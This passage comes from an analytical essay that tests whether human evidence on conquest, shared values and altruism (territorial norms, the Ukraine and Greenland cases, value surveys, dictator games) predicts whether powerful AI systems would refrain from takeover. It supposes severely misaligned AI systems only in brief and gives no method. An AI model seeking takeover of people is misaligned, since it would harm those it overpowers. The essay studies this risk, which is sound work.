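Most of the support for the second premise comes from the period after the Second World War, while the record up to 1914 gives strong reason to doubt it. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, Zacher (2001) observes that states' use of force to change borders had declined markedly over the previous half-century. He still counts forty attempts to take territory in that time, but relatively few succeeded. He attributes the decline to a shared norm that states should not take land from one another by force.

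In *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal reports that nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer do. Since 1945, states have hardly ever violently extinguished one another, and she attributes much of this to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. Before then, a state's weakness was a poor guide to whether it would survive, and its location mattered more. A "buffer state" between two rivals was in particular danger, because each rival feared that the other would take it and neither could credibly promise not to. A rival with no wish to rule the buffer state for its own sake might still take it, simply because it valued its own security and distrusted the other rival.

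*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) used more comprehensive data and found that attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had realised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Today they more often seize a small area and hope to avoid a war, a tactic known as the *fait accompli*. They have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the victim is less likely to fight back. In 2010, for example, Nicaraguan soldiers entered a patch of border wetland claimed by Costa Rica, which has no army. The International Court of Justice ruled for Costa Rica five years later.

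Altman infers that states hold back because starting a war is dangerous, not because they object to changing borders. If he is right, this is evidence against the alignment hypothesis. A government that had come to care about its neighbours, or that wanted nothing they had, would presumably leave their small islands alone too. We would expect this pattern if governments still wanted land but took less of it when taking more would be dangerous. Altman also argues that most of the evidence for the norm's influence does not survive the new data. If so, Zacher and Fazal are right about the trend but wrong about its cause. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, likewise finds that the territorial norm doesn't adequately explain the changes, and points out that peace treaties and declarations of war have declined along with conquest.

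Some of these seizures may not reflect what a government wants. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land, or the ethnicity of the people on it, usually can't explain why states take such small areas. They think the causes often lie in military officers' career incentives, and that people often seize territory to be seen seizing it.

Governments' public statements are much more uniform than their behaviour. According to an essay in Aeon, virtually every national government accepts territorial integrity as a basic principle, and hardly anyone openly defends annexing conquered land. Someone who read only these statements would think that states had nearly identical goals.

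Counts of conquest also miss many takeovers in the sense used here, because a state can control another without moving the border. The Soviet Union dominated Hungary and Czechoslovakia for four decades without annexing either, and sent in tanks when their governments tried to loosen its control. Such counts can also include cases that may not have been takeovers. Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) classes the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, though the United States wanted to replace the regimes, not take the land. Whether these were takeovers depends on how much control the United States meant to keep. Domination has therefore probably declined less than conquest has.

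### Russia's war on Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had more than three times Ukraine's population, roughly ten times its military budget, and thousands of nuclear warheads, while Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the invasion as an outlier among recent violations of the norm against conquest, because Russia was trying to capture an entire sovereign country.

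The Russian government apparently expected to defeat Ukraine within days. Almost five years later, it holds about 19 per cent of the country, including Crimea, which it annexed in 2014. An AFP analysis in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* found that Russian forces gained just under 20 square kilometres in November 2026. They had averaged about 10.5 square kilometres a month since May, compared with hundreds a month in the two previous years. An autumn push towards the town of Dobropillia had not broken through by the start of December, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026).

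President Zelenskyy is willing to freeze the war along the current front line. He warns that Russia wants another 6,000 square kilometres and would lose a million troops taking them (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands*). At the average pace since May, capturing that area would take about 48 years. In early December, Ukrainian, European and American officials met to prepare for peace talks with Russia (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*).

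Russia's stated motives for invading Ukraine don't fit well with the idea that closeness produces restraint. In an essay published seven months before the invasion, Vladimir Putin argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. He also complained about the expansion of NATO, the Western military alliance, and about the treatment of Russian speakers. He may not have believed everything he said. But if he did believe that Ukrainians were really Russians, he had a reason to think they belonged under his rule and wouldn't fight hard to stay out of it.

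The war also shows that a visible advantage can be misleading. Russia looked strong enough to dominate Ukraine, but it couldn't, at least once other countries were sending Ukraine weapons. There may be many other pairs of countries in which the stronger state appears to be sparing the weaker one, but its generals think they might lose a war.

### American claims on Greenland

Greenland has about 57,000 inhabitants and no army of its own. Denmark, which is responsible for its defence, has about 6 million. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to take the island by force and announced extra tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying, "We need Greenland for national security." Later that month he ruled out force but still demanded ownership. He said that people don't defend land they only lease, according to The New York Times' *Trump's Greenland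 deal with NATO said to involve small pockets of land* (2026).

The allies showed that an attack would harm the United States too. According to CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, they warned that it could put NATO itself at risk, and Denmark and several other European countries sent more forces to the area. These forces could hardly have defeated the United States, but with them there, an attack would have meant shooting at allies. European leaders also discussed tariffs and other economic measures against the United States.

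In September the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a security agreement. Diplomats had spent months on the wording and waited for the right moment to show it to Trump, according to The Irish Times' *Trump once vowed to ‘own’ Greenland. He settled for something far less* (2026). Outlook India's *Denmark Rejects Trump's Claim US Has Secured Greenland, Says Island Remains Danish* lists the terms. The United States may open two more bases, expand its existing one and install part of a missile-defence system. The agreement also restricts investment from countries that pose a security threat, and it reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. Greenland's parliament approved it, and the Danish parliament then ratified it unanimously on 19 November. Trump nevertheless told reporters that "we got Greenland", and Danish officials replied that Greenland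 was still part of their kingdom.

The United States did refrain in the end, which supports the second premise. The case gives less support to the fourth, because the American president threatened to take the territory even though the countries were old allies with similar political systems. Between January and September, the likely harm to the United States from an attack grew, and so did the amount it could get without one. An agreement that provides the bases and the missile defence leaves much less to gain from a takeover, which lowers G. Still, we can't know what would have happened without the European response, and American voters or officials might have stopped an invasion for reasons of their own.

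### Barnett's example and the replies to it

Many weak countries live undisturbed beside strong ones. Matthew Barnett, who doubts that AI systems would find a violent takeover worthwhile, has used such cases to argue against the idea that weak parties need the strong to care about them. He says people are usually quite selfish and often dishonest and cruel, yet they mostly get along. He also points to groups that have almost no power relative to the United States and survive even though Americans don't particularly care about them.

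If Barnett is right about what Americans feel, his example fits the second premise but removes one of the main supports for the third. α is near zero and the gap in power is vast, yet the weaker groups still exist, so concern can't be what protects them. The example can't rule out goal compatibility, though, because the United States may want nothing that these groups have.

One reply is that survival is the wrong thing to measure, and that one should ask whether the weak suffer serious harm or exploitation. Monaco's history shows why the measure matters. France, which surrounds it on land, annexed it during the Revolution and held it until 1814, but has not needed to do so since. In 1962, when Charles de Gaulle objected to French citizens avoiding tax there, France put up customs barriers, and within a year Monaco had agreed that many of them would pay French tax. Monaco survived, and France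 got its way. (This is a mild example, and many people would side with de Gaulle.)

The same critic asks for examples of individual people who had a decisive advantage over someone else, with very little risk of punishment, where the weaker person was not in great danger. The critic's own examples are dictators, slaveholders and husbands in highly patriarchal societies, all of them bad. This seems broadly right about institutions that gave one person legal power over another, but less clearly right about everybody with such power. Most parents don't harm their babies, even though most could do so without anyone finding out. But parents love their own children, so this shows that strong concern can restrain people without showing that strangers have enough of it.

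The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, are strangers to the states that could have dominated them. They number perhaps a few hundred at most and shoot arrows at visitors. In 1880 a British officer landed with an armed party and carried off an elderly couple and four children. The couple soon died, and he sent the children back with gifts. Today the Indian government forbids outsiders to go near the island, and it didn't punish the islanders when they killed an American missionary in 2018. Britain and India both had overwhelming power over the islanders, so the power gap can't explain why India treats them differently. The islanders have nothing that India badly needs, but India protects them even though ignoring them would be less trouble. This is some of the better evidence that concern, or at least a norm based on it, can restrain a state.

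The critic also doubts that the United States is restraining itself at all, because trade and "soft" economic exploitation probably benefit it more than force would, and it can no longer occupy other countries successfully. The critic says that when differences in technology were bigger, we had the age of colonialism.

The gap in destructive power between the United States and a small poor country is surely larger now than the gap between Britain and Sudan was in 1898. But strong countries seem to have become less able to govern a population that doesn't want them. The United States overthrew the Taliban government of Afghanistan in a couple of months, then spent twenty years failing to replace it with one that would last. Since takeover means lasting control, the ability to govern matters more here than destructive power. On this reading, the great powers gave up their colonies when holding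 them became harder, and their present restraint is little evidence of what they would do if it became easy again.

Barnett replied by asking why anyone should assume a low risk of punishment. The risk depends largely on laws and social norms, and he expects AI systems to live under norms too, probably including one against murdering humans. He allows that these norms could fail if almost all AI systems were severely misaligned, but he thinks this unlikely because people will care a lot about making them ethical. His answer reasonably describes the present world, where few people or countries are beyond punishment. It also implies that his example depends on constraints. The critic asked what happens without them, and the Chatham Islands are better evidence of that than modern Monaco.

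### Groups that are missing from the record

Looking only at the weak groups that exist today overstates how often the strong spare the weak, because it leaves out the groups that were destroyed. Suppose that 100 weak groups each have one strong neighbour, and that 40 of these neighbours conquer and destroy the weak group beside them. A century later, an observer would find 60 weak groups, all with restrained neighbours, although only 60 per cent of the strong groups showed restraint. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to start with a list of the original 100.

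Nearly half of the states on Fazal's list, which starts in 1816, no longer exist. Some of them joined larger countries more or less willingly, as several German states did, so this share overstates the danger. But lists of states also tend to leave out peoples whom the great powers never recognised, which understates it. The political scientist Douglas Lemke has gathered data going back to 1810 on what he calls territorial contenders, groups that controlled territory without recognition or could keep a government out of it. A notice of his book by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that the sovereignty norm after 1945 seems to have lowered death rates more among these contenders than among recognised states. This is odd if the norm works by protecting recognised states. It also means that the improvement since 1945 isn't just a result of counting only the countries that had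 survived until then.

Today's strong groups are also a selected sample. Several became strong by conquering their neighbours and may now have most of the land they want. *The Return of Conquest?* makes this point about Woodrow Wilson, who defended territorial integrity after the United States had finished expanding across the continent and had no clear ambition to take more land. An observer who first looked at the country then might credit its values for its restraint, and would not see the Native American nations whose land it had taken among its neighbours.

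The cases in this section are also biased in the other direction, because historians write more about conquests than about invasions that never happened. These cases are famous mostly because somebody attacked or threatened to, so they can't show how often strong groups refrain. Even before 1945, a strong state left most of its weaker neighbours alone in most years. But a takeover can last for centuries, so a strong group that attacks only once in a hundred years may still end up ruling most of the people around it.

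## How similar people's stated values are

The third premise, that strong groups' goals largely coincide with those of the people they could dominate, is partly a claim about what people want, which psychologists and economists have surveyed in nearly every part of the world. Their surveys mostly measure how similar people's values are, and similar values alone can't stop a group from taking over. But the surveys are the largest body of evidence on how alike human goals are, and both sides of the argument appeal to them.

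### A ranking that most nations share

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts values into ten types according to their underlying aims. *Benevolence*, for example, covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards people one is close to. *Universalism* covers social justice, equality and the welfare of everybody else, while *power* covers wealth and authority. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) uses surveys in which people rated several dozen values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The surveys covered roughly representative samples in 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries, and about 19,000 students in 54.

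In all three sets, benevolence came first on average and power came last. Universalism and self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) were close behind benevolence. Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each country's ratings of the ten types with the average ratings of the other countries. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern, and 0 would mean no relation. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 countries, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

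The black African samples fitted less well, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Respondents in these samples rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Schwartz and Bardi suspect that some of these answers were unreliable, because rating abstract words on a numerical scale is a strange task for many people. But the rankings from the African countries were very similar to one another, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, so people there probably do rank values somewhat differently.

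There can be real differences between two groups' values even when they are highly correlated. Teachers and students put the ten types of values in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, but they differ significantly on eight of the ten.

Power ranks last, which is encouraging for the alignment hypothesis because it suggests that most people don't live for control over others. Benevolence ranks first, but this is less encouraging than it sounds, because benevolence concerns one's own circle. Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared ranking by what a society needs to function. Families and other close groups fall apart if their members don't support each other, so every society teaches its children to do so. Universalism matters mainly when people have to deal with outsiders, and Schwartz and Bardi suggest that it might threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict with another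 group. If they are right, nations have similar values largely because each has to hold itself together, which a nation can do while robbing its neighbour. Hume made a similar criticism of human generosity.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) checked whether the agreement depended on one questionnaire. They used three surveys with nearly 170,000 respondents in total: Schwartz's original survey in 67 countries, the World Values Survey in 62 countries, and a survey in 19 European countries that describes imaginary people and asks respondents how similar they are to them. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and they reject strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity looked like a value that people share within countries but not between them.

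In 2019, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues published a study of ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. They searched for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property. The judgement was favourable in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anybody.

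This is strong evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but they may approve of it only within their own group. Bravery and loyalty to one's group are on the list, but an invading army needs both, and the Māori who took the Chatham Islands presumably admired them.

### Measuring the overlap between two groups

Correlations between national averages hide how much individuals vary. Another approach is to ask how much of one group's range of answers the other group shares. Suppose that answers in two groups follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal spread, and that the averages differ by d standard deviations. The curves cross halfway between the averages, at a distance d/2 from each. The shared area consists of the tail of each curve beyond that crossing point, and each tail has area Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below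 x. So

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) applied this measure to 86,272 people in 60 countries, using the sixth round of the World Values Survey. They compared answers on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten value types, trust in strangers, and views on homosexuality, dishonesty and domestic violence. The table gives some values of the formula, with a comparison from their work where one closely matches.

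| Gap between averages, d | Overlap | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | |
| 0.39 | 85% | Average gap between two countries |
| 0.5 | 80% | Americans and Yemenis on trust in science |
| 0.8 | 69% | |
| 1.0 | 62% | |
| 1.6 | 42% | Indians and Libyans on trust in science |

Psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.8 large, though even then the groups share more than two thirds of their answers.

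The stated values of men and women overlapped by 97 per cent on average. Income, age and education groups all overlapped by 96 per cent, and religious denominations by about 90 per cent. Countries were the least alike, but still overlapped by 84 per cent.

Overlap can be low even when both groups are on the same side of a question, so Hanel and colleagues also measured the gap between the two medians as a share of the whole scale. Indians and Libyans share only 42 per cent of their answers about science, yet the typical person in both countries trusts it. Out of 41,821 comparisons, only 274 had both an overlap below half and a gap of more than half the scale. All 274 were between countries. (This is a lenient test. Two groups could be a long way apart and still pass it.)

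Economists found a similar pattern in the Global Preferences Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018. It covers 80,000 people in 76 countries and measures patience, willingness to take risks, trust, altruism, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. Differences between countries account for roughly 7 to 14 per cent of the variation, depending on the trait, and the rest is between people in the same country.

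These percentages and the overlaps turn out to be two ways of reporting much the same thing. Let s be the share of the variation that lies between countries, and assume that country averages follow a normal distribution too. Two countries picked at random will then differ, on average, by

d = 2√(s/π) / √(1 − s)

If s is 0.1, d is about 0.38 and the overlap is about 85 per cent. Hanel and colleagues found almost exactly the same average gap between countries, although they used different questions.

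### Where countries disagree

The best-known picture of human values, by contrast, shows orderly and lasting differences between societies. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built this cultural map from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The 2023 version sorts countries into eight groups, according to *Cultural values and digital gap*. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's estimate that the two axes explain 71 per cent of the cross-cultural variation among societies, and reports correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 between successive waves of the survey.

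But the map is based on each country's average answers to ten questions (*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, 2025). Averaging removes the disagreements among people in the same country. If a tenth of all variation were between countries, two axes that explained 71 per cent of that tenth would explain only about 7 per cent of the variation among individuals. So even if the map is a good guide to how Sweden differs from Pakistan, it can be a poor guide to how one Swede differs from another.

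Some of the differences are large. The smallest overlap Hanel and colleagues found was 6 per cent, on whether abortion, homosexuality and similar behaviour can be justified. On a scale from 1 to 10, the median was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in the Netherlands and Sweden. Views on domestic violence also differ. The overlap between Rwanda and Sweden was 28 per cent, although the average person in each of the 60 countries leaned towards thinking it unjustifiable.

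Another large study, the Moral Machine experiment of 2018, asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing somebody. Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People everywhere tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Overall, young characters were spared more often than old ones, by 49 percentage points. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries, and a cluster centred on Latin America had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The visitors chose to take part, and many were young men, so the results don't represent whole countries.

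### Forty years of divergence

Between 1981 and 2022, the values that people reported in the World Values Survey became less alike from one country to another. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) describes the analysis behind this finding, which measured the spread between national averages on 40 questions about values. Across all 40 questions, the spread grew by 28 per cent. It grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom, with increases of 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience. When interviewers first asked about obedience, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis thought it important. In the latest round, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

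More countries joined the survey over the years, and adding unusual ones would raise the spread even if nobody's values changed. So the researchers also followed a fixed group of 33 countries from the 1990s to the 2010s. Those countries diverged too, but almost entirely before the 2010s. The divergence is mostly between rich Western countries and the rest, while neighbouring countries have tended to become more alike.

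Other findings point the other way, but don't quite contradict this. Kaasa and Minkov's *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (2020) compared about 28,000 people in 18 countries in the late 1990s with about 30,000 people in the same countries later. It found a general shift towards the culture of rich Western countries, though the size of the shift depended on the questionnaire. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports a study of nearly 270,000 people in which those with more education held more Western values. Gaps in values can widen even when everyone moves in the same direction, if those in front move faster, so the spread of universities won't necessarily bring convergence.

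The survey's eighth wave, which University of Michigan's *World Values Survey (WVS)* dates to 2024–2026, should help to settle whether the divergence has stopped.

Talhelm suggests that modernisation sometimes gives people the resources to express differences that were already there. In Hong Kong the share of people who thought children should learn responsibility rose from about 19 to 52 per cent as the city grew richer, while in Canada, which grew at a similar rate, it fell slightly. He quotes the historian Fernand Braudel, who thought that poverty had kept past civilisations "within a very narrow range of possibilities". Talhelm offers this as a model to test and doesn't claim that it holds for every value. If it is roughly right, people's goals are similar partly because they have had few options, and one would expect the goals of very powerful people to be less similar. Carlsmith and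 Alexander likewise say that human value systems agree in familiar cases and diverge in extreme ones.

### Two readings of the same answers

Values can diverge markedly while people remain mostly alike. Suppose two countries' average answers to a question differ by 0.3 standard deviations, and the gap then grows by 28 per cent, to 0.38. The overlap between their answers falls only from 88 to 85 per cent, so one researcher could truthfully report a marked divergence and another that the two peoples were still mostly alike. Both would report a big change only on the most divisive questions. For example, if a gap of 0.5 grew by 141 per cent, the overlap would fall from 80 to 55 per cent.

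The overlap also depends on whether questions are considered one at a time or together. Suppose two countries differ by 0.4 standard deviations on every question, which gives an overlap of 84 per cent on each. If answers to different questions are unrelated within each country, then by Pythagoras' theorem the distance between the two countries' averages over k questions is 0.4√k standard deviations. For ten questions the distance is 1.26 and the overlap is 53 per cent; for twenty questions the overlap is 37 per cent. It would be hard to tell which country someone came from by their view of obedience alone, but with twenty answers one could usually guess right. Real answers are related to one another, so the overlap usually declines less steeply. Still, two populations can be "more than 90 per cent similar" on the average question and differ a good deal in their whole outlook.

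The relevant figure depends on what the similarity is supposed to explain. Two peoples who have to live under one set of laws need to agree on far more than two governments choosing whether to cooperate against a disease, which need to agree on only one thing.

### How similar peoples can still come into conflict

Small differences in the average become large differences at the extremes. If two countries of 10 million people differ by half a standard deviation in average hostility to foreigners, their distributions overlap by 80 per cent. But if fanatics are people at least three standard deviations above the calmer country's average, that country has about 13,500 of them and the other has about 62,000, more than four times as many. Even 13,500 people could make up a fair-sized militia, so two countries with identical distributions could each supply enough fanatics to start a war.

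Whether they do start one depends partly on who runs the country, and leaders aren't a random sample of the public. Suppose that the desire for power follows a normal distribution, and that each extra standard deviation of it makes a person three times as likely to reach high office. The average office-holder is then ln 3, or about 1.1, standard deviations above the public average, which is nearly three times the average gap between two countries. The true multiplier is unknown, but some selection seems likely, because people who don't want power rarely put up with what it takes to get it. The low rank of power in Schwartz and Bardi's surveys is therefore weaker evidence about governments than about the people they govern. Two heads of government might well resemble each other more than either resembles their own voters. If they share a love of power, their similarity is like that of Francis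 I and Charles V, who both wanted to rule Milan.

A single disputed issue can also divide people who agree about nearly everything else. *Leavers and Remainers after the Brexit referendum* compared 1,506 British people who had voted on opposite sides about leaving the European Union. The two camps overlapped by 90 per cent on average across a range of important variables, and by more than half even on prejudice against immigrants. A high average can hide a sharp disagreement on one question. For example, two groups that overlap by 95 per cent on nineteen questions and by 20 per cent on the twentieth have an average overlap of 91 per cent.

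Countries differ most on moral and sexual questions, which can be harder to settle than others. According to *What Kinds of Value Motives*, people tend to see their opinions on moralised issues as objectively grounded and not open to negotiation, which can make them less tolerant of anyone who disagrees. There is also no obvious compromise on whether abortion is murder, as there is on how high a tariff should be.

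Conflict can grow even when values stay the same. Stanford CDDRL's *Polarization in the United States Reconsidered* summarises research by the economist Klaus Desmet, who looked for clusters of Americans with similar values. The gap between the clusters stayed about the same over time, but by 2017 the average Democrat and the average Republican had moved apart until their values matched those of the clusters. Desmet suggests that politicians had discovered which values would mobilise voters. Tracking only the underlying values would have missed the growing hostility between the parties.

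Between countries, it is harder to tell whether differences in values or rivalry came first. In *Clashing Values*, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) found that a cultural divergence accompanied Europe's new geopolitical division between 1990 and 2014. Different values may have pushed governments apart, or rivalry may have given each side a reason to stress its differences.

### Miller's case against a single set of human values

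The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks people's interests conflict too much for there to be one set of human values. He criticises the common idea that AI systems should be aligned with "humanity" and asks which humans people mean. He points to misalignments among individuals, families, companies, states and religions, which powerful AI could make worse. He agrees that the world could in principle be better in ways that would please almost everyone, but says agreement is increasingly hard to find once an issue becomes political. Even a cure for ageing would have opponents, because many people believe death is natural and good. A few groups openly favour human extinction, and an AI aligned with them would try to bring it about.

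Some of his readers replied that this sets the standard too high. One wrote that nobody needs a complete theory of human values to see that someone dying of cancer should be saved. Another said he didn't mind if the United States government failed to share all his values, so long as it didn't decide to kill him. On this view, alignment only has to rule out a range of outcomes that nearly everybody agrees are horrible.

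Miller partly agrees, saying that most people in most cultures think murder is worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. He also likes the idea of inferring a general consensus from the laws and constitutions that complex societies have developed over centuries.

The surveys are compatible with his argument because most of his examples are conflicts of interest, which can arise between people with very similar values. His readers' minimal agreement would support the alignment hypothesis more if it covered domination, but people can agree that murder is wrong without agreeing to leave weaker countries free. Britain, for example, still hanged murderers at home when its army conquered Sudan.

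If Miller is right, the third premise of the argument about restraint is false, and something other than shared goals explains why strong groups mostly refrain from takeover. His view would also weaken one reason for dismissing the human record, even though he is worried about AI.

### What the questionnaires leave out

Hanel and colleagues used a questionnaire with an item describing a person who thinks it is important to be rich and own expensive things. Two people who both say this is very like them count as perfectly similar on this item, even if they are suing each other over a business. Surveys of general values rarely cover what people want from one another, so they provide little evidence about whether people's goals are compatible.

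These surveys come somewhat closer to measuring concern for others. Universalism, which is about the welfare of outsiders, ranks second or third in most of the world, and the Global Preferences Survey asks how willing people are to give to good causes. But people can tell an interviewer that they care about equality without giving anything up. Schwartz and Bardi answer that people's ratings predict some of what they do, including how they vote and whether they cooperate. They add that in Finland and Israel, a wish to look good didn't explain the ratings. None of this shows how much people would give up for a stranger, which is what α measures. Researchers have tested that more directly in experiments with real money.

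The samples also include few people who could order an invasion. Some don't represent the country they stand for. In Schwartz and Bardi's main set, employed white people in one town stood for South Africa, and Shanghai factory workers stood for China. Awad (2025) reports in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* that samples from outside the West are still a small proportion of those in leading psychology journals. Every survey described here compares people only with other people, so we can't tell from them whether an overlap of 84 per cent is high or low compared with the overlap between people and an agent whose goals came from somewhere else.

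Abstract words make people look more alike than they are, because two people can care about the same value and disagree about what it requires. In a speech in Baltimore in 1864, during the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln said that "we all declare for liberty", but that some meant each man could do as he pleased with himself and the product of his labour, while others meant some men could do as they pleased with other men and the product of other men's labour. Both sides would probably have given liberty similar ratings on a survey scale from −1 to 7.

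## How much people care about the welfare of others

Economists have tested how much people care about others by giving subjects money and letting them decide how much to share with a stranger. These experiments give rough estimates of α, the weight people put on others' welfare relative to their own.

### What dictators give away

The simplest of these experiments is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give to a second player, usually an anonymous stranger, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred of these experiments, with 616 treatments in total. On average, dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent split it equally and 5 per cent gave it all away.

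Turning these gifts into a value of α requires an assumption about what money is worth to people. Suppose an extra dollar matters less the more dollars someone has, so that welfare rises with the logarithm of money. A dictator who gives away a share s of the pot then chooses s to maximise

ln(1 − s) + α ln(s)

Giving slightly more reduces the dictator's own welfare at a rate of 1/(1 − s), while the other player's gain is worth α/s to him. He gives until the two are equal, so s = α/(1 + α), or α = s/(1 − s). Giving 28 per cent therefore implies an α of 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39. Giving 10 per cent implies 0.11, and an equal split implies 1.

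This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that welfare grows with the logarithm of money. If every dollar were worth the same to everyone, a dictator with an α of 0.39 would value a dollar given away at only 39 cents, so he would keep everything. To use this α in the takeover condition, we therefore have to measure gains and losses in welfare, not money. Dictators also vary widely around the average. More than a third behave as if α were about zero, and the few who give everything away would have an infinite α.

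An α of 0.39 would be enough to restrain a group in every row of the worked example, where the highest α needed was 0.30, for a takeover certain to succeed. But people probably care less than this in real conflicts. The stakes in most dictator games are a few dollars, and a 2019 meta-analysis by Andrea Larney and two colleagues found that dictators give a slightly smaller share when the stakes are larger.

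People playing the dictator game also know they are in an experiment. In 2013 the anthropologists Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer described a version they had run at bus stops in Las Vegas. A man who said he was late for the airport gave people casino chips and suggested they could share them with a stranger standing nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment gave the stranger anything. People who knew about it gave about as much as players usually do in dictator games.

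### When dictators can also take

A powerful group can take from its neighbours as well as give to them, but the standard dictator game allows only giving. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5. In the ordinary version, the dictator could pass on any part of the extra $5. In other versions, the dictator could also take $1, or up to $5, from the other player. In the last version, both players had first earned their money by sorting post for a charity for half an hour.

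To estimate α from these results, we can extend the formula to a recipient who already has money. If the dictator starts with Y and gives g to a recipient who starts with y, then α = (y + g)/(Y − g). The last column of the table applies this formula to the average transfer in each version.

| What the dictator could do | Share who gave something | Average transfer | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 71% | $1.33 | 0.73 |
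| Give, or take up to $1 | 35% | $0.33 | 0.55 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 | 0.20 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 6% | −$1.00 | 0.36 |

(The first value is higher than 0.39 because it counts the $5 that each player started with. If dictators thought only about the extra $5, they gave away 27 per cent of it, which implies an α of 0.36.)

Half as many dictators gave money when they could also take $1. If people had a fixed α, the option to take would change the behaviour only of those who would otherwise have given nothing, since someone who wanted to give $2 would still want to give $2. List suggests that people infer from their options which social norm applies. When a dictator can only give, keeping everything is the most selfish choice and looks bad. When he can take $5, keeping just what he has looks rather decent. Nicholas Bardsley had found much the same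 in an earlier experiment, published in 2008.

Engel reported that a take option had no significant effect across the experiments he had gathered, which seemed to contradict List and Bardsley. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014 and found most of his results robust, but not this one. After they corrected his coding of the take option, it reduced giving by a statistically and economically significant amount.

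Other evidence suggests that people are reluctant to take what belongs to someone else. When the players in List's experiment had earned their money, 66 per cent of dictators neither gave nor took anything, and 28 per cent took. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 experiments in which dictators could only choose how much to take from the other player. Dictators left the other player with more in these experiments than in ordinary dictator games.

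Conquest is more like these last experiments than like sharing a windfall, because the people in the weaker country already own their land. But the reluctance to take depends on believing that the other side is entitled to what it has. European governments that denied non-European peoples any sovereignty did not accept this, so they could take a country without feeling that they were robbing anyone.

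### Compatriots and foreigners

The players in a dictator game usually come from the same university or town, whereas most people who could suffer a foreign takeover are foreigners to those deciding on it. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) tested how much nationality matters by giving 18,411 people twelve decisions each. In each decision, the person had 10 units and could give any number to a partner, who would receive double. The partner had the same choice. Someone who thought only about these payoffs and valued every unit equally would give if their α was above 0.5, because the giver lost one unit for every two the partner received.

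People gave about 41 per cent of their units on average. They gave 0.22 standard deviations more to compatriots than to foreigners or people whose nationality they didn't know. This difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries and in the same direction in the other three. The difference was about as large when people thought the researchers would publish their choices under a pseudonym as when the choices stayed private. It was not noticeably smaller in richer or better-governed countries.

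A gap of 0.22 means that what people give to compatriots and what they give to others overlap by about 91 per cent, using the same formula as for values earlier. So most people treat a foreigner nearly as well as a compatriot, at least with money in an experiment. Part of the gap may not reflect concern, because people also expected compatriots to give more. Romano and colleagues found that people were favouring their compatriots rather than trying to harm foreigners, but they admit that their game is poorly suited to detecting a wish to harm, because no player could impose a loss.

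Most of the units were hypothetical. People in Brazil, India and Poland behaved no differently when real money was at stake, but all ten units together were worth only 25 minutes of the average wage. People who are generous with that amount may be much less generous with something as valuable as a province.

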